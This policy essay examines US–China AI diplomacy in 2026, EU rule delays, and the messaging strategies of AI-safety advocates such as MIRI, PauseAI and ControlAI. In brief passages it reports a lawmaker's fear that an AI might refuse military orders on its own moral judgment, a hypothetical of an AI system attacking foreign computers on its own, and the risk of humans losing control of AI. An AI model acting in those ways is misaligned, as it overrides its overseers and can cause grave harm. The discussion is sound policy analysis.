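In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the free world's survival depended on beating China to superintelligence, and called for a trillion dollars' worth of computing and energy infrastructure. He started an investment fund named after the essay, which grew to more than $1.5 billion and invested mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. A few months after the essay appeared, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the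 Manhattan Project to build general AI.

The fund is fairly direct evidence that a message about AI's power can attract investment. The link to the commission is weaker, because its members had many other reasons to worry about China by then. Both events came after ChatGPT's success, which had already made AI one of the most attractive investments in the world. Spending on data centres would probably have risen enormously even without the essay.

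Fear of AI can also create competitors. Researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left to found Anthropic, hoping a more careful company would set a better example. It may have done so, but it also became one of OpenAI's main rivals.

The content of a warning probably matters a great deal. Aschenbrenner argued that the winner would gain overwhelming power, which in the game raises the payoff from racing alone. A warning that nobody could control superintelligence lowers that payoff. Many public warnings contain both ideas, and an ambitious listener can remember only the power. No one has tested this on officials or investors.

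Chinese reactions to the September 2026 warnings suggest that the warnings failed to win over people in China, but they are not evidence that anyone there sped up AI development in response. On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would hamper global governance of AI. A professor at the University of Hong Kong told Forlini that Amodei's essay was an attempt to keep a vanishing market lead.

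### Official positions in China and Europe

Chinese leaders speak more favourably of international AI rules than American leaders do. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, while China endorsed multilateral oversight. The next month, Xi Jinping proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), on the September 2026 summit, describes Xi as urging safeguards and Trump as resisting curbs.

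This language commits China to little. Xi can call for human control without slowing any Chinese company, and a new international body would give Beijing more influence over rules that Washington now largely sets. Chinese officials have also not accepted the idea of a slowdown. But China does have binding rules, and since 2023 companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public. The assessment deals mostly with political content, but its existence weakens the claim that only American companies would face any rules.

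Distrust is strong in China as well. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared losing the race. They also expected tighter American controls, which they believed would push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. Many influential people on each side do not expect the other to slow down.

The European Union has adopted a broad AI law, but concern about competitiveness has affected it too. In April 2025 the European Commission said it wanted Europe to become a global leader in AI. That November it proposed postponing the law's requirements for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the proposed date was August 2028.

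The Commission presented the delay as part of a plan to simplify regulation and make European companies more competitive. But the technical standards that companies needed were also not ready, so competition explains only part of the delay. The proposal left in place the separate duties on developers of the most capable general models, so it mostly affected rules on present-day harms. Europe's worry was economic, not military, which suggests that a government can loosen its rules without believing in a race to superintelligence.

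### The Trump–Xi talks of 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI at the White House in September 2026 and again in Shenzhen in November. The two governments published documents covering some of what they agreed, but other parts are known only from what an American official said afterwards.

| Commitment | Month | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | September | Written statements from both governments |
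| A channel for communicating about AI incidents | September | Written statements from both governments |
| Human involvement in all military decisions that use AI | November | Spoken account by the US treasury secretary |

The two September texts are nearly identical. The American one is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the Chinese one is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The next exchange is set for "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text. The White House also announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text still uses "AI".

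Neither government explained what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. If an American system attacked Chinese computers on its own, a quick call through the channel could stop Beijing from treating the attack as deliberate, which would make an accidental war less likely. But the channel would not show either country how fast the other was training new models, so it would do little to build the trust that slowing down requires.

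At the November meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

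The claim that Trump and Xi reached an agreement on military AI rests on Bessent's remarks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. A person is "involved" whether they approve a list of targets in a few seconds or spend an hour checking each one. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing. The 2026 agreement covers far more decisions but is much less well documented.

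Even the written commitments were more than some observers expected. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a prize essay by Yaqi Li written before the September summit, warned that the two governments might not agree on any framework for AI while Trump was president. Li was more optimistic about researchers. Experts from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have met twelve times since 2019 and written a shared glossary of AI terms, and in 2024 scientists from both countries agreed on five "red lines" that AI should not cross. Li conceded that this work rarely reaches policymakers, but governments would need something like it to agree on what inspectors should look for.

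In Putnam's terms, the presidents stayed well inside their win-sets. Neither the dialogue nor the incident channel required a vote in Congress or imposed a cost on an American or Chinese company, so both were easy to announce in the same month that Trump rejected a slowdown. American companies can therefore still oppose a domestic safety rule by pointing out that China has not agreed to a matching one.

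## Which public messages do advocates of safety rules favour, and why?

Advocates of safety rules disagree about how to win support for them. Some tell the public plainly that AI could kill everyone, some talk about jobs and children, and some work with officials while few voters are paying attention. Others think societies should concentrate on preparing their institutions to cope with powerful AI.

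No one has shown that any of these strategies produces safety rules. Plain warnings have won over more British legislators than political insiders expected, but they have not won over the government. Messages about jobs and children motivate more people, but those people may want a different law from the one advocates seek.

### Stating the extinction risk plainly

Someone who asks for an international halt to AI development without mentioning extinction leaves out the main reason for it, since a halt would be an odd response to fraud or biased software. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has for years followed this argument for speaking bluntly.

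In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI complained that people who advise it to soften its tone assume it doesn't understand politics. It had considered the alternatives and chosen to be blunt. MIRI's *Communications in Hard Mode* states the aim: "We need our words to be understood to mean what they say." MIRI accepts that people may discount it or stop inviting it for a while, as long as it keeps its reputation as "straight shooters".

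PauseAI also warns openly about extinction but expects many people to dismiss the idea as crazy at first. Its *Communication Strategy* therefore tells campaigners to defer to experts, use simple language, show their emotions and emphasise uncertainty.

Fear of extinction gives people a direct reason to support testing, a pause or a treaty. But it moves few people to act, and extinction came last in both tests of what motivates the public. It also tends to support rules that only a minority prefers. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* compares the 20-year prison terms in Sanders and Casar's bill to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Those terms seem proportionate to people who think superintelligence is as dangerous as a nuclear weapon, but absurd to others.

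An industry campaign would probably attack the belief itself, as Trump did when he called the danger a hoax. Companies would find it harder to satisfy these supporters with small concessions, because parental controls and retraining schemes don't address extinction.

### ControlAI's meetings with lawmakers

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prohibit superintelligence, has taken the blunt message directly to politicians. Its British campaign is unusually well documented, though mostly by the group itself or its allies.

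Leticia García Martínez, who leads the work, began briefing British politicians in late 2024. In the first of her two accounts, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025), she estimated that 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. One staffer thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. A parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop it from developing a dangerous system.

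She advises against opening with the unsupported claim that AI could cause extinction, because listeners will ask a campaigner they have never met to prove it. She showed lawmakers the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and its list of signatories. About a third of those she met agreed to support ControlAI's campaign.

By February 2026, García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 14 of them only to staff. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she reports that staffers and MPs had warned her group that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians did. The first ten were the hardest to persuade. Once there were 40 or 50 supporters, they started introducing their colleagues. She had expected large differences between parties, but a politician's background usually mattered more.

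The statement's wording makes the signatures harder to interpret. It begins by reporting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called for the risk of extinction to be a global priority. A politician can agree that they said this without thinking extinction is likely. The statement also says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, but it asks only for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, which the government had already promised. ControlAI's campaign was blunt about the danger but started with this fairly mild request, then moved on to the case for a prohibition as parliamentarians learned more.

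In a later letter, in September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the stronger policy, a ban on developing superintelligence in the UK, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced the bill three days before the letter's date. In remarks quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, he urged colleagues to "take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union.

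The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. In October it was still struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). Later that month another MP, Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, planned to use a Commons debate to call for binding rules and an international agreement (Mansfield, 2026, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*). ControlAI had put superintelligence on Parliament's agenda but had not changed government policy.

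Was the campaign unusually efficient? The forum writer lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, compared it with eight other British campaigns. The post discloses that its two authors belong to a group that works with ControlAI. By May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed, including 93 at Westminster, and about three staff members had worked on the British campaign. The post concludes that briefings won more supporters per staff member than other methods. Its own figures allow a check against Zero Hour, a climate campaign that it considers the closest comparison:

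ControlAI: 125 signatories ÷ 1.33 years ÷ 3 staff = 31 per staff member per year

Zero Hour: 246 signatories ÷ 5.5 years ÷ 1 to 2 staff = 22 to 45 per staff member per year

ControlAI is ahead only if Zero Hour's staff was near the top of that range. The comparison also counts signatures rather than laws passed. Friends of the Earth's campaign for climate legislation used far more staff, but it ended with the Climate Change Act of 2008. As lgonza acknowledges, many campaigns win parliamentary support but stall before they change the law.

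There is also no control group. Politicians who accept a meeting about AI risk are probably more open to the argument than those who don't, and news about AI might have persuaded some of them without a meeting. The record is still good evidence against the prediction that no politician would sign.

ControlAI's experience with politicians doesn't contradict the poor results of extinction messages among the public. The group offered politicians a 45-minute briefing in which they could ask questions, whereas a voter usually sees a headline. Politicians can also do more about the danger. One interrupted García Martínez to ask what they could do. She now suggests next steps earlier in the conversation, which fits the research on fear appeals.

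ControlAI is trying the same approach elsewhere. Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, counted 279 lawmakers whom the group had briefed by March 2026, and its work led to hearings in the Canadian Parliament. ControlAI reports on its US page that it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff. Most must have been staff, since lgonza counted only 18 members.

### Leading with jobs and children

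The Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, want campaigners to start with harms that people already recognise. Trippenbach and colleagues, who include staff of both, argue that extinction is a poor place to start because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. These explanations come from research on other subjects. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that no one has tested them on AI directly.

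In their five-country survey, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. They also looked for people who would be easy to mobilise, and recommend two politically active groups that together represent about 51 million adults in those countries. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI a lot but fear for their own jobs. "World Guardians" feel more secure at work but worry about society, and 60% of them think there is too little AI regulation.

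World Guardians also tend to be socially progressive. A movement that relied heavily on them could make AI safety look like a left-wing cause, which would be a serious handicap in the US Senate.

The plan depends on what Trippenbach and colleagues call "spillover". After a teenager's suicide, for example, legislators might require companies to test chatbots before release, submit to independent audits, accept liability and protect whistleblowers. Officials could later use the same powers against catastrophic risks. The researchers compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy, though they don't claim AI policy will develop the same way.

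They also warn that a campaign could stall after winning something superficial, such as parental controls. OpenAI did introduce these after the Raine lawsuit. There is no evidence that anger about chatbots helped California pass its separate law on catastrophic risk.

Companies would have trouble attacking a campaign to protect children. They could more easily answer a campaign about jobs by promising new jobs, as the California Chamber of Commerce did in its poll on SB 1047. Concessions may threaten a children's campaign more than attacks do, because a company that gives parents what they asked for can end the campaign before it takes up testing.

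### Would someone worried about their job support model testing?

Suppose an accounts clerk expects AI to replace her. A campaign about jobs persuades her to write to her legislator, who is considering four proposals.

| Proposal | Effect on her job or income | Effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tax companies that replace workers with AI | Slows job losses or pays for support | Little |
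| Ban data centres in her town | Little | Little, unless many places do the same |
| Test powerful models before release | Little, if the model passes | Reduces it, if the tests work |
| Pause development of more capable models | Delays some job losses | Reduces it, if rivals pause too |

The tax addresses her problem most directly. She might support the data-centre ban as a protest, though the software that replaces her can run anywhere. Testing does little for her, because a model can pass every safety test and still do her job. If testing makes AI more reliable, her employer may be keener to use it.

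She would probably still tell a pollster that she supports testing, as most Americans do. But a politician who gave her the tax and dropped the tests would keep her vote. Of the four proposals, only a pause clearly serves both aims, so a campaign about jobs may build more support for a slowdown than for testing.

The number of people a message mobilises is therefore the wrong measure of its value to an advocate of testing. A better one is:

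pressure for a rule = people mobilised × share of them who press for that rule

In the British trial of messages, the message about jobs scored 58 on an index of willingness to act, and the message about extinction scored 14. If those scores were proportional to the number of people mobilised, the jobs message would mobilise about four times as many. It would then produce more pressure for testing as long as the people it mobilised were more than about 24% (14 ÷ 58) as likely to press for testing as those mobilised by the extinction message. That is a low threshold, but no one knows whether it is met. Researchers could find out by showing people different messages and then letting them choose which of several laws to write to their legislator about.

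Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction headlines did not make people care less about present-day harms, but they did not draw conclusions about whether messages about present-day harms reduce concern about extinction. A long campaign about jobs, for example, could leave people thinking that unemployment is the only serious danger from AI.

### Working quietly with officials

Most voters will never have a view on what a safety test should measure or who should run it. Officials and experts have to settle such details, which may be easier before the parties have taken sides. Private meetings also let politicians admit what they don't know. García Martínez found that lawmakers valued the chance to ask "silly questions".

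*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes a low-key subcommittee roundtable in April 2026 where members of Congress from both parties shared their worries about AI. One was concerned about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, and another about AI-made pornographic images of real people. A third feared that an AI system might stop the American military from using lethal force because it judged this immoral. No single rule would have satisfied all the members.

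The law professor Spencer Overton told the lawmakers that constituents were looking to them, not to companies, for protection, according to SecurityWeek. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported that in September, Sanders planned a closed-door briefing for both parties with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and other experts. Sanders was also preparing his bill to ban superintelligence, so advocates can combine private briefings with public campaigns.

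The main weakness of quiet work is that companies do much more of it. Using official records, lgonza counted 314 meetings about AI between industry and ministers at Britain's technology department from late 2024 to the end of 2025, about five a week. Industry voices outnumbered others by 8.7 to 1, and ControlAI had no meetings there. These figures fit Culpepper's argument that business is strongest when voters aren't watching. But they don't show that companies got what they wanted, and ministers have good reasons to meet with industry.

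This process could produce a technical rule on testing or incident reports. Officials would hear the full case for it, including the risk of extinction, but voters would not, so few people outside government would know enough to defend the rule if companies later tried to weaken it.

### Reforming institutions and building resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to improve quickly and transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation depends mainly on how fast people and organisations can change. They think AI executives who predict a century of progress in a few years ignore this, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing AI down as the main way to keep society safe.

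Kapoor and colleagues are equally critical of people who want to protect existing institutions from change. For example, AI may find new drugs faster, but clinical trials will still take years. Some people end the discussion there, whereas the researchers want to know how regulators could make trials faster and more efficient.

Some advocates of safety rules call resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want protections that work even when someone misuses a model. For example, hospitals might fix software flaws faster, or laboratories might screen orders for dangerous DNA.

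Such measures need not slow any AI developer, so the argument about losing to China has little force against them, and AI companies would have little reason to campaign against them. Professions that the reforms would disrupt are more likely to oppose them. For example, Kapoor and colleagues criticise bans on AI-enabled legal advice, but some lawyers will want to keep these bans.

Their message candidly describes what they believe, but its political appeal is unknown. They are founding a research organisation rather than a mass campaign, and voters have rarely rewarded preparedness. Promoting resilience also does little to build demand for safety rules on developers.

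They disagree with MIRI most deeply about whether society would get a chance to recover. Better defences can limit a cyberattack, but if humans permanently lose control of AI, there may be nobody able to repair the damage. Kapoor and colleagues report that in their first tests, AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. This is a reason to doubt the fastest forecasts, though such results can go out of date within months.

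Writers disagree even about which words to use for AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor called AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. The education writer Audrey Watters rejects the label and treats it as a rhetorical choice in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026). In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (2026), Sinha argues that the language of superintelligence misdirects public concern and derails policy, whether people use it to frighten or to promote.

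### Should advocates shape opinion at all?

Some people object that a group seems to be treating voters as a tool when it has already decided which law it wants and then tests 18 messages to see which one makes people act. They argue that public support gives a rule less legitimacy if people demand the rule only because campaigners found the right words.

The objection is too broad if it rules out choosing what to say first, because every speaker must do so. AI companies also spend heavily on persuasion, and they would not stop if safety advocates did. A more useful test is whether the message would still persuade people who knew why the campaigner had chosen it.

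Campaigners who really do worry about jobs can pass this test with a campaign about jobs, but only if they say openly that they also want rules against catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues published their strategy and advise campaigners to link everyday harms to wider rules, which is fairly open. But they explain that vivid stories can make people overestimate how common a harm is, and still recommend such stories "regardless of how common they may be". Campaigners could reduce this problem by giving the best available figures alongside the story.

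Blunt warnings can also mislead. García Martínez states as fact that no one can develop superintelligence safely or controllably, but many researchers who think it is dangerous are not certain of this. Elsewhere she gives campaigners better advice, which is to be open about how sure they are. They should not imply that extinction is certain if they think the chance is 10%, or call it a remote possibility if they think it is likely.

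Advocates also have a practical reason to be candid. García Martínez warns that politicians compare what they are told, so a campaigner who changes the message to please each party will lose their trust.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly can show what people want without letting campaigners choose the message. Organisers select members of the public by lottery, adjusting the selection so that the group resembles the population. The members hear from experts who disagree, discuss the subject over several days and make recommendations. The format suits AI policy because many voters know little about the options, and ordinary polls don't give them time to weigh the drawbacks.

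In November 2023, during the week of the British government's AI Safety Summit, the campaign group Connected by Data brought together a People's Panel on AI with 11 members. They followed public events about AI and then made recommendations, including a global body to govern AI and help for workers whose jobs AI changes. The panel did not treat international control and jobs as rival causes, though it was too small to represent the country.

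In 2019, two citizens' juries of 18 members each spent five days considering whether AI systems should explain their decisions if doing so made the systems less accurate. Most jurors preferred accuracy for medical uses such as diagnosing strokes, but they gave explanations much more weight in recruitment and criminal justice. A poll with only a general question about whether AI should explain its decisions would not have shown this difference.

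Neither exercise measured how much progress people would give up for safety, or whether they would accept strict rules if China did not. Organisers can also steer an assembly's result through their choice of question and experts. Supporters and opponents of safety rules could reduce this problem by preparing the briefing together, as the AI Policy Institute and Dean Ball did with their poll on SB 1047.
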